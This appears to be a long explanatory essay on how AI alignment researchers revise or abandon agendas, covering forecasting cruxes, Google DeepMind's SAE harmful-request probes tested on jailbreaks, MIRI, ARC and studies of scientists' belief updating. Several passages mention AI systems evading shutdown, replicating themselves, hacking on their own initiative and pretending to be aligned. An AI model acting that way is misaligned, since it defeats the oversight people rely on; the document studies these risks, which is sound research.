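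The value of discrimination (VOD) concerns two people, with probabilities a and b. Rosenberg and colleagues measure their disagreement by adding the divergence in both directions, which simplifies to

D = (a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

The value of discrimination is the present disagreement minus the disagreement to expect once both people know the answer:

VOD = D now − [p × D if C + (1 − p) × D if not-C]

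Here p is the probability whose odds are the geometric mean of the two people's odds on C. A positive result means the answer should bring them closer together, and a negative result means it should drive them apart.

Of the two invented researchers who disagree about monitoring, she is 80% confident that it deserves investment and he is 25% confident, so their current disagreement is 0.55 × log(12), or 0.594. If a test showed that a model could evade the monitor, her confidence would fall to 30% and his to 10%. If the test showed that it could not, her confidence would rise to 90% and his to 70%. Either way, their disagreement would fall to 0.117, so the test would remove 80% of it.

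### What the participants would have updated on

The real cruxes were much weaker. Even each participant's most informative question provided a median of only 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. The table gives each group's median percentage for a selection of questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of catastrophe has halved | 2.43% | 0% |
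| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

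Each group had only 11 people, so chance could have produced much of this ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues checked by drawing many new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing repeats, and ranking the questions each time. The question about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group. Among the sceptics, the order of most questions was noise, although the superforecaster question ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws.

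The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group will find all three abilities. It was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. For the median pair, given the aliases Blake (0.20%) and Yael (22.9%), the answer should remove 5.35% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues convert that to 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between them, but the 5.35% is measured on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the gaps in percentage points instead gives a fall of about 1.0 point.

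If evaluators do find these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because her estimate would rise to 30.5% and his only to 0.22%. If nothing turns up by the deadline, hers would fall to 19.4% and the two would converge. The expected convergence depends on their disagreement about how likely the finding is, which Yael puts at 31.5% and Blake at 15%. By Yael's own figures, the gap in percentage points would stay the same on average, since she can't expect her estimate to move in a known direction.

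The same rule limits what any sceptic can promise, since someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of it later reaching 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest more generally that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would settle much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. The monitoring pair is an exception because their dispute depends on one fact that nobody has tested.

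A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found that the evaluators' question allowed an easy reading and a much harder one, which would take a team of human engineers. Even the best crux might therefore need someone to decide which reading applies.

Before 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. One question was whether three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's plan, would halve their estimates. Riley, a concerned participant whose own estimate was 30%, would lower it to 15% if they did and raise it to 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would not change hers. Learning the answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by 10% on average, more than for any other question. Rosenberg and colleagues think that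 participants were not simply deferring to their peers, and more likely assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only if surprising evidence had come to light.

Participants also sometimes agreed that an event mattered but drew opposite conclusions from it. When asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten said the risk would be higher and eight said it would be lower. Some took such growth as evidence that dangerous AI was on its way, and others as evidence that people can control powerful AI.

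One question that may be close to an answer is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it shows power-seeking behaviour, which includes hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the answer may depend on whether OpenAI's response counts as an attempt to disable them. In 2023 the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% given a YES and 0.12% given a NO. The median concerned participant put it at 30% and 18%. An alarming event could therefore resolve the question as a YES and widen the disagreement.

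### Better questions from interviews

In its second experiment, FRI looked for stronger questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2100. Each then named events that would substantially change that estimate and were at least 10% likely, either outright or given an earlier event in the same chain. Linking such events gives a conditional tree, a branching diagram in which each probability depends on the events above it.

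The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how either answer would change their view of extinction, and McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate the value of information. They compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, and chance alone would produce so large a difference only about 2.5% of the time. Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

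The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and the platforms don't select for informativeness about extinction. The ratio is also relative to a very low base. The best platform question, about success in aligning very advanced AI, provided 0.28% of the maximum, while the best new one, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and an ineffectual response, provided 6.3%.

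The eight raters were also fairly sceptical about AI risk, so the ratio reflects what would change sceptics' minds. The raters favoured questions about concrete harm, while the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and successful alignment. Still, the result is a reason for a monitoring group to be wary of adopting a question about transformers just because a market already quotes a price for it. Interviewing the group's own members and critics would probably work better, though it is slow. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

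### Expected and actual updates

The results above are people's predictions of how their beliefs would change. The 2023 collaboration contains a little evidence on whether such predictions are accurate. Many of the concerned participants had not expected particular AI policies to change their estimates much, yet one of them went from 60% to 30% within two months, partly because public attitudes had shifted and a slowdown looked more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues call these two facts inconsistent.

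Part of the explanation may be that most of the questions were about specific laws by 2030, while what changed that spring was how seriously people took the danger. One exception was a question about whether at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem. The median concerned participant put the risk at 25% if they did and 21% if they did not, perhaps because so much public worry by 2030 would suggest that something had gone badly wrong. In 2023, when public worry rose for other reasons, it reassured people.

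The answers also depended on how long people thought. In quick forecasts, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37% if two AI-caused disasters of increasing size occurred. After about an hour on a polished version of the question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 forecasts, 2% of the total, for being logically incoherent.

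One sceptic found an inconsistency in his forecast without help, by asking what would change his mind. He told a colleague that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. He then realised that his forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the first report's referred to "potential and pitfalls". Publication adds outside scrutiny of the method, but whether people update as they said they would has yet to be tested. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues list a follow-up from that date as a possible next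 step. FRI also runs panels that question the same experts repeatedly, which could reveal changes of mind sooner.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. It happened in 2025, so the experts were closer. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much accuracy on such questions should raise confidence in a group's estimate for 2100.

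### From beliefs about catastrophe to choices of agenda

Neither experiment asked participants what research they would do. A lower estimate of the probability of catastrophe doesn't show that one agenda has become better than another, and it can make people less willing to switch. Suppose a researcher's estimate halves, and the value of both agendas in the earlier worked example halves with it. If her switching cost stays at 2, the probability of a paradigm change above which she should leave her agenda rises from 69% to 85%.

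FRI's measure also differs from the value of information in decision theory. The sign in that example provides 16% of the maximum information even if the researcher would lose so much by moving that seeing it would not change her choice. A group that picks triggers by this measure alone could choose an informative question whose answer never changes what anyone works on.

The finding about peers applies more directly. A researcher could reasonably treat three respected colleagues leaving her agenda as evidence that it was failing. But colleagues also leave for money or a better job, and if everyone waits for others to leave first, no one will leave. Colleagues' published probabilities would be a better sign than their departures.

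Someone could repeat the collaboration with a question about research as U, such as whether outside monitors will still be able to follow the best model's reasoning at the end of 2029. Half the participants would work on monitoring and half would expect it to fail. Along with their forecasts, they would record the probability of U at which they would stop taking on new monitoring projects. They would spend an hour on each question, because the ten-minute answers shifted so much. Most questions would resolve within a year, so checking could start before 2030.

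The organisers would need to ask participants for their beliefs just before and just after a question resolved. A starting figure, like Christiano's 25%, may be out of date by the time the answer comes, so they should check whether each person's odds moved by the promised factor.

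## Alignment agendas that were dropped or redirected

Some alignment groups have already had to decide what to do when evidence turned against their work, and a few have published accounts of what happened. The same questions apply to each case: what the group believed, whether it had said beforehand what would change its mind, what evidence arrived, how long the change took, and what outsiders could read about it.

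### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. A single number rarely stands for anything recognisable. One explanation is that the model uses more concepts than each list has entries, and so spreads every concept over many entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to reverse this. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

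x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each z is the strength of that direction, with all but a few equal to zero. Training penalises the SAE for poor reconstruction and for using many directions at once. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents, and hope that each one matches a concept the model uses.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked extensively on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in August 2024 it released a large set of them for Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. But no one has a list of a language model's true concepts, so no one could check directly whether the SAEs had found them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team described an indirect test. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious aims, such as noticing that a model is only pretending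 to be aligned, SAEs should already let researchers do something that simpler methods could not. They looked for a task that other people cared about, with a measurable result, where SAEs might have an edge. They would count SAEs as promising if the SAEs beat a well-built baseline, or came close while working in a clearly different way.

This resembles a trigger, but the team published the standard together with the result. Smith and colleagues mention no earlier decision about what the team would do if SAEs failed.

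The task was to detect when a user is asking for something harmful. The team fed requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and read its activations at one layer. To make the task harder, it wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and made other requests innocent without changing their wording, for example by asking only how many words they contained. It trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

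The baseline was a linear probe, about the simplest detector possible. It takes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the request if the total is high. The other detectors did the same with one to a few dozen SAE latents. The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar data, but thought that a detector limited to a few meaningful latents would ignore accidental patterns and so might do better on unfamiliar prompts.

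The linear probe handled unfamiliar prompts better than the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents did. The researchers scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, and it scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. When the team gave a linear probe the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost information that the task needed.

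SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, which led the researchers to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. Otherwise the linear probe, which outperformed the SAEs, would presumably have learned to rely on those differences.

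### Why the team changed course

Smith and colleagues write that these results alone were not enough to make them change direction. Other groups had reported failures at about the same time in other kinds of detection, in making a model forget things, and in steering its behaviour. Most of the clear successes came from rather contrived tasks. The team was worried by how hard it had been to find a convincing case in which sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods.

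Weak signs can add up. Consider a researcher who is 50% confident that SAEs are a major advance, and a test that has a 50% chance of failing if they are and a 90% chance if they are not. One failure should lower the researcher's confidence to 36%, and four independent failures should lower it to 9%. The real fall should have been smaller, because different groups may have trained their SAEs in similar ways, making their failures less independent.

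The team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool. It said it could imagine returning to this research if someone made significant progress on the method's main faults or if it found an especially important and tractable direction, but it did not say how it would measure either. It planned to study the differences between related models and to interpret models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length. It also published an unfinished improvement to SAE training so that others could build on it.

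Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the test was poor. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with a latent for every concept in the model, might not produce better detectors for unfamiliar prompts. He thought the experiment instead tested whether detectors generalise better when they rely on a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to have expected that they would. He added that a linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about a model, so the probe performing better is stronger evidence against interpretability as a whole than against SAEs.

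Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harm might only partly match the human label. A detector trained to predict the human label would then do better without the model's concept, although anyone trying to understand the model would want that concept. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied to Marks that the probing result was only one of several reasons for the change. He thought SAEs should be able to find things like harmful intent if they are to be useful. He also said his team disagreed about how much weight the test deserved.

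After the result, Smith and colleagues became less sure that even an ideal SAE should have won, and they list several explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few basic concepts, which would suggest a fundamental problem with the method. Or the SAEs may have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly, in which case better training could help. As in Duhem's problem, the failed prediction did not show which assumption was wrong. The team could have avoided some of the argument by writing down before the test what a loss would mean.

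Many researchers had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts, and Marks accepted that they had good reason to change their minds a lot. He had always treated SAEs as a rough tool, so he had less to revise.

### Later evidence on sparse autoencoders

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues raised a different doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, about the scores that had made SAEs look good. They built artificial data from 3,200 features they had invented, so they knew the right answer. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 of the features. They then trained four kinds of SAE on the data, each with a dictionary of the correct size.

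In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. The SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. But three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All of them found mainly the most common features and missed the rare ones, which is a serious weakness if the concepts that matter for safety are rare. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none, so SAE design makes a large difference.

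Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions that had some parts held at or near random values. In the mildest version, each direction in the dictionary had to stay within 37 degrees of its random starting point, which still left plenty of room for learning. This version scored 0.88 on a test of how well another AI model could describe what a latent responds to, and the full SAE scored 0.90. When the directions could not move at all, the SAEs did clearly worse at some tasks, such as editing single facts, where they scored about 0.6 against about 0.73 for the full SAE.

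Korznikov and colleagues describe this as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. It still bears on the 2025 decision. If a nearly random dictionary scores almost as well as a trained one, a high score is almost no evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The Google DeepMind team was right to want a different kind of test, even if the one it chose was open to dispute.

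### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Google DeepMind team published its change of direction about seven months after releasing its SAEs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, changed direction more than once, over a period of years. MIRI (2024) recounts that it originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem.

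From 2013 MIRI's main subject was agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. One problem was how a system should reason about a larger world that it is part of. Most of this work did not depend on how anyone would build AI. MIRI hoped the work would clear up confusions that might otherwise mislead developers, but did not expect it to show them directly how to build a safe system.

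DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go with fairly general learning methods. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists this among its reasons for thinking AGI somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035. The paper also gives more weight to futures in which AGI resembles the machine learning systems of the time.

MIRI's main new projects looked for a replacement for machine learning. Its *2018 Update* (2018), published under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares, explains that an AGI built on principles like those used in 2018 would be too opaque to align in practice. Soares and his colleagues wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be as widely useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start. The belief that a paradigm will last can therefore lead one group to study it and another to try to displace it.

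In 2017 MIRI planned to reassess in the autumn how much effort its exploratory work deserved, but it did not say how much progress would be enough to continue. Soares also predicted, on a five-point scale, how much progress MIRI would make that year on five public topics, and printed the previous two years' predictions and results beside them. By MIRI's own grading, five of those ten earlier predictions were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. The exploratory work had no published prediction because it was private, although it became MIRI's largest effort.

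In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In December 2020, nearly four years after the work began, Soares announced in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

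Soares could not say whether MIRI's research had gone slowly because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He argued that alignment researchers work to a deadline, so they should give up work that is going too slowly even if it might eventually succeed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old research, and others began exploring other directions. A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision to drop the research. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, about three times its 2017 budget, and received more than $6 million from supporters that year. Because it kept most of its technical work private, outsiders still cannot judge whether it stopped too early or too late.

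### From research to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it prioritized policy and public communication over research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI gives two kinds of reasons for shifting its focus from technical work towards policy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarises the change as growing pessimism that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hope that governments would act. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly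 suspended frontier AI research. It had never published how pessimistic about technical work, or how hopeful about policy, it would have to become before changing its focus.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should do more technical work to support regulators. A commenter questioned the pessimism about alignment research, arguing that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter added that conceptual breakthroughs often come suddenly, as Einstein's did, so years of slow progress are weak evidence about the next ten. That may be right, but the same argument would justify patience with almost any agenda.

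### An agenda that does not depend on the architecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, kept to a theoretical agenda while language models came to dominate the field. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account, explains that ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically by analysing the model's calculations. Evaluators who only run a model on test inputs will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a billion uses. Someone who understood the calculations could, in principle, estimate the failure rate without seeing a failure.

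ARC's central conjecture is that, for any architecture, some method can estimate a system's average behaviour from its internal workings at least as well as running it on random inputs. The conjecture covers typical systems whose connections are set at random. ARC already has a method that beats random testing for simple neural networks, and wants specialists to extend it to transformers and other kinds of computation.

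Training gives a model structure that a random model lacks, so ARC also needs a way to describe that structure. The ARC researcher's example is AlphaZero, the game-playing program that fails the first of Schulz's conditions for monitoring. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random starting point contain all the information about the trained program.

An agenda stated this generally gave ARC little reason to change course when language models became dominant. But it still depends on how developers build AI. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code would reveal nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. A finished model could be equally unreadable, so ARC plans to track its structure as it forms during training. If a system kept learning after release, someone would have to keep tracking those changes.

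The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe structure, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". He does not specify a deadline, how many examples would have to fail, or what ARC would do in response. He also says that ARC has spent very little time on what a model should be aligned to and will not be able to test its ideas on that for years.

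Working at this level of generality protects ARC from a paradigm shift, but its methods may arrive too late. Soares gave up on MIRI's project for the same reason. A condition for abandoning ARC's agenda should therefore depend on progress. For example, it could name a few simple problems and a date by which somebody should have solved one.

### Ngo on how alignment work followed the paradigm

Most alignment researchers instead worked on language models. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* (August 2026) that they also helped create the paradigm they now study.

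Ngo begins with Christiano's idea of "prosaic" AGI, which developers could build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano argued that researchers could do useful work on existing methods without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Ngo thinks events have borne out Christiano's prediction, but he objects to what people used it to justify.

OpenAI researchers trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and justified this as alignment work. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, pressed for larger models partly because he wanted one capable enough to discuss human values with people. Another team let a model search the web, arguing that this would make it more honest. That project led directly to ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into the field. Ngo concludes that the distinction between alignment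 research and research that makes AI more capable has lost most of its meaning.

Ngo attributes this mainly to how easily people can imagine a future in which their own work helps. A favourite argument, about "overhangs", was that if researchers use up the easy improvements now, later progress will be slower and so less dangerous. Ngo says this argument has become unfalsifiable in some sense, because its defenders can always imagine a world that would have been worse. Popper made the same complaint about theories that could explain anything. According to Ngo, nobody named in advance an observation that would count against the overhang argument.

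If Ngo is right, a paradigm's success is not wholly independent evidence that a researcher chose the right agenda, because her colleagues' work may have contributed to that success.

Ngo quotes Christiano's earlier defence of this work. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. Without human feedback, he argues, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change. He would also rather the decisive training run cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since spending would then have less room to jump suddenly. Ngo replies that OpenAI's testers preferred a model trained on feedback to an ordinary one with more than 100 times as many parameters, so the feedback probably mattered a great deal.

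Ngo's account cannot be conclusively tested. It relies partly on memory and private conversations, and he admits that it is hard to know why any particular person accepted an argument. He includes himself among those at fault, saying he once voted down a critical post, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

MIRI's experience also complicates Ngo's case, because MIRI refused to follow the leading paradigm and its alternative failed. Ngo now favours using agent foundations, MIRI's older subject, to align neural networks. If that worked, it would be the kind of recovery Lakatos thought critics should allow for.

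### A pledge that Anthropic rewrote

None of these groups had made a full advance commitment. Anthropic came closer with its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, introduced in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

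The change is reasonable, since a company that stops while its rivals carry on may lose its influence over the technology and hardly reduce the danger. But Anthropic could have foreseen that pausing would set it back when rivals were close. It could have written the exception into the original pledge and specified how small its lead must be for the exception to apply.

The rewritten version is harder to check because outsiders would have to judge both the safeguards and the lead. Still, Anthropic published the new text, so anyone can compare it with the old one. That comparison is impossible when a group quietly stops mentioning a promise.

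### Failed results and new paradigms

The four research cases differ most in what caused the change.

| Case | Condition stated beforehand | Time taken | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's SAE research | A standard for success, published with the result | About seven months after the SAEs' release | Failed results |
| MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent | A review date without a threshold | Nearly four years | Slow results and a deadline |
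| MIRI's move to policy | None | About three years after the 2020 failure | Lost hope in research, stronger language models, public opinion |
| ARC's theoretical work | A warning sign without a date | No change of agenda | None |

Google DeepMind's team tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models and found that a simpler method did better on the same models, so no paradigm shift was involved. MIRI's case comes closest to one. MIRI had hoped to supply alternative foundations for AI, and the success of large neural networks left it less time to do so. But it had already given up its main project when GPT-4 appeared, and it then moved out of technical research instead of starting a new technical agenda.

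No group here dropped a method because the kind of AI it had studied disappeared from the frontier, so these cases are only indirect evidence of how researchers would behave if that happened. Dropping a method might well be harder then, because a group knows when its own experiments are due to produce results, but a new paradigm would probably first appear in somebody else's systems. A group should probably write one trigger for the failure of its method and another for the disappearance of the systems it suits.

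Published cases are also a biased sample. Groups can drop an agenda without announcing it, or persist with a failing one and publish papers that do not describe it as failing. Google DeepMind's team and MIRI both write for an online community that values candour. LessWrong's moderators featured the SAE post partly because it reported negative results and explained the change of strategy. An academic group whose next grant depends on its method has less reason to report negative results or a change of strategy.

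Suppose 40 agendas have failed, groups have dropped ten of them, and four of those groups wrote about it. Someone who read only the published accounts would find four failed agendas, all sensibly dropped, and would not learn that 30 other groups had carried on. To find out how often groups drop failed agendas, someone would have to list agendas when they begin and check on them years later.

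## Whether scientists change their minds and their subjects as they said they would

Studies of other sciences avoid some of the bias in published accounts of dropped agendas. Some record what people believed before a result came out, and others track every paper in a large database, regardless of what the authors later said about themselves.

A researcher can break an advance commitment by failing to change her mind when the evidence arrives, or by changing her mind but continuing the same work. The evidence on whether scientists change their minds is more encouraging than the evidence on whether they change subjects.

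### Psychologists who predicted their own change of mind

McDiarmid's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, comes closest to testing whether scientists update as they said they would. It used several projects in which many laboratories together repeated well-known social psychology experiments. McDiarmid asked psychologists about the original findings before the new results were public, and asked the same people again 1 to 1.5 years later. Of the 1,820 who completed the first round, 1,096 remained in the analysis, mainly because many did not return for the second.

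Each psychologist read summaries of three studies. One study had asked 180 people in the United States and Hong Kong to mark on a map of an imaginary city where someone of high or low social status might live. The Americans tended to place the high-status person further north, and the people in Hong Kong further south. The planned replication had about 2,350 participants. For each finding, the psychologists estimated the effect's size and the probability that it was more than trivial. McDiarmid counted an effect as trivial if the groups differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

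McDiarmid randomly chose some participants to also read the plan for the replication and predict what they would believe after each of six possible results, which ranged from a small effect in the opposite direction to a very large one. In the second round, everyone read the actual results and gave new estimates. McDiarmid did not remind them of their earlier answers, so nobody could simply copy them.

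McDiarmid also worked out what a perfect Bayesian would believe. In the dissertation's example, a psychologist's best guess at an effect is 0.25, and she is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1. If her uncertainty follows a bell-shaped normal curve, the curve's standard deviation is 0.145. The replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The combined estimate weights each number by the inverse of its variance:

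(0.25/0.145² + 0.05/0.05²) / (1/0.145² + 1/0.05²) = 0.07

The new curve has a standard deviation of 0.047. Only 27% of it lies above 0.1, so her confidence that the effect is more than trivial should fall from 85% to 27%.

The next table gives the average confidence that an effect was more than trivial, grouped by whether the replication should have lowered or raised that confidence.

| | Before | Their own prediction | Actual | Bayesian model |
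|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should have fallen | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Should have risen | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

McDiarmid had expected people to change their minds less than they predicted, but they changed them more. They moved only about three points more than predicted after disappointing replications, but about ten points more after encouraging ones, because they had predicted that encouraging results would hardly move them. *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021), UC Merced's announcement of the journal version, gives the simpler summary that psychologists are good at predicting how their beliefs will change.

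They still moved much less than the model required. The averages imply that disappointing replications divided the odds of a real effect by about 4, when they should have divided them by about 31. Encouraging replications multiplied the odds by 1.9 instead of about 18.

So a researcher may predict fairly well how far she will change her mind, but that may be far from how much she should. Suppose the sign in the earlier switching example has a Bayes factor of 4, enough to take a researcher from 30% to 63%, above the 54% at which a free move is worthwhile. If she discounts evidence as heavily as these psychologists predicted they would after bad news, she will write down a factor of about 1.7. When the sign appears, she will move to 42% and stay with her agenda, exactly as she promised. Her mistake would be the factor she wrote down, which critics could have challenged before anyone knew the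 result.

### Why the psychologists moved too little

Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because a psychologist may doubt the model's assumption that the replication tested the same effect as the original study. Someone who thought, after seeing the result, that there was a 40% chance the replication was irrelevant would end up at 0.4 × 63% + 0.6 × 5%, or about 28%, which is the observed average. But a gap remained among people who rated the replication's quality highest and saw only minor differences from the original. After disappointing results, their average confidence was 17%, compared with the model's 4%.

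Assuming a normal curve could also exaggerate the shortfall, since people with more certain beliefs should move less. McDiarmid calculated that removing the shortfall would require the psychologists' starting beliefs to be about 2.75 times narrower than the model assumed, which seems a lot.

Earlier experiments had found that scientists judge studies more harshly when the results contradict their views. McDiarmid looked for the same habit in three ways and found little of it:

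- People who had believed firmly in the original effect did not clearly lower their opinion of the replication's quality after seeing its result, or discover more differences between the two studies.
- People with a personal stake in a finding lowered their confidence more than others did when the replication failed. Among people who had started equally confident, a stake did make a difference in the expected direction, but only by about two percentage points for each step on a five-point scale.
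- People who rated themselves expert in confirmation bias were no better at updating. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility moved slightly further in the right direction.

McDiarmid's alternative explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever they learned first, whether or not they care about it. If so, giving researchers the calculation would help more than telling them to be less defensive.

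The study's design limits what alignment researchers can learn from it. Participants answered a questionnaire about short summaries, and no project, job or grant depended on their answers. McDiarmid acknowledges that many may have guessed the study's purpose and tried to appear open-minded. None of the eight hypotheses was about differences between participants who had made predictions and those who had not, so the tests do not show whether making a prediction helps people live up to it.

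Other studies also find that psychologists' beliefs respond to evidence. In the first of two studies reported in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, average belief in a theory was 25% when none of the results was statistically significant and 33% when one was. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* describes a project in which separate teams tested whether religious people report greater well-being. Afterwards, 45% of the teams found the hypothesis more plausible, 10% found it less plausible and 45% had not changed their view, though a four-point scale would hide small changes. The share of teams that considered the hypothesis likely rose from 74% to 95%. Because most teams already believed it, the project shows how readily researchers accept welcome results but provides little evidence of how they respond to unwelcome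 ones.

The psychologists changed their minds much more than the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and concerned participants, who argued for eight weeks and barely changed their estimates of how likely a catastrophe was. But they had seen results, whereas the forecasters had mostly heard arguments.

### Two theories of consciousness and an agreed test

A psychologist reading about someone else's experiment is in an easier position than a researcher whose own theory is being tested. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two theories together in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, with leading proponents of both as co-authors.

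Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network lies mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that people become conscious of something when networks, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front, amplify information about it and broadcast that information widely. Supporters call this sudden amplification "ignition".

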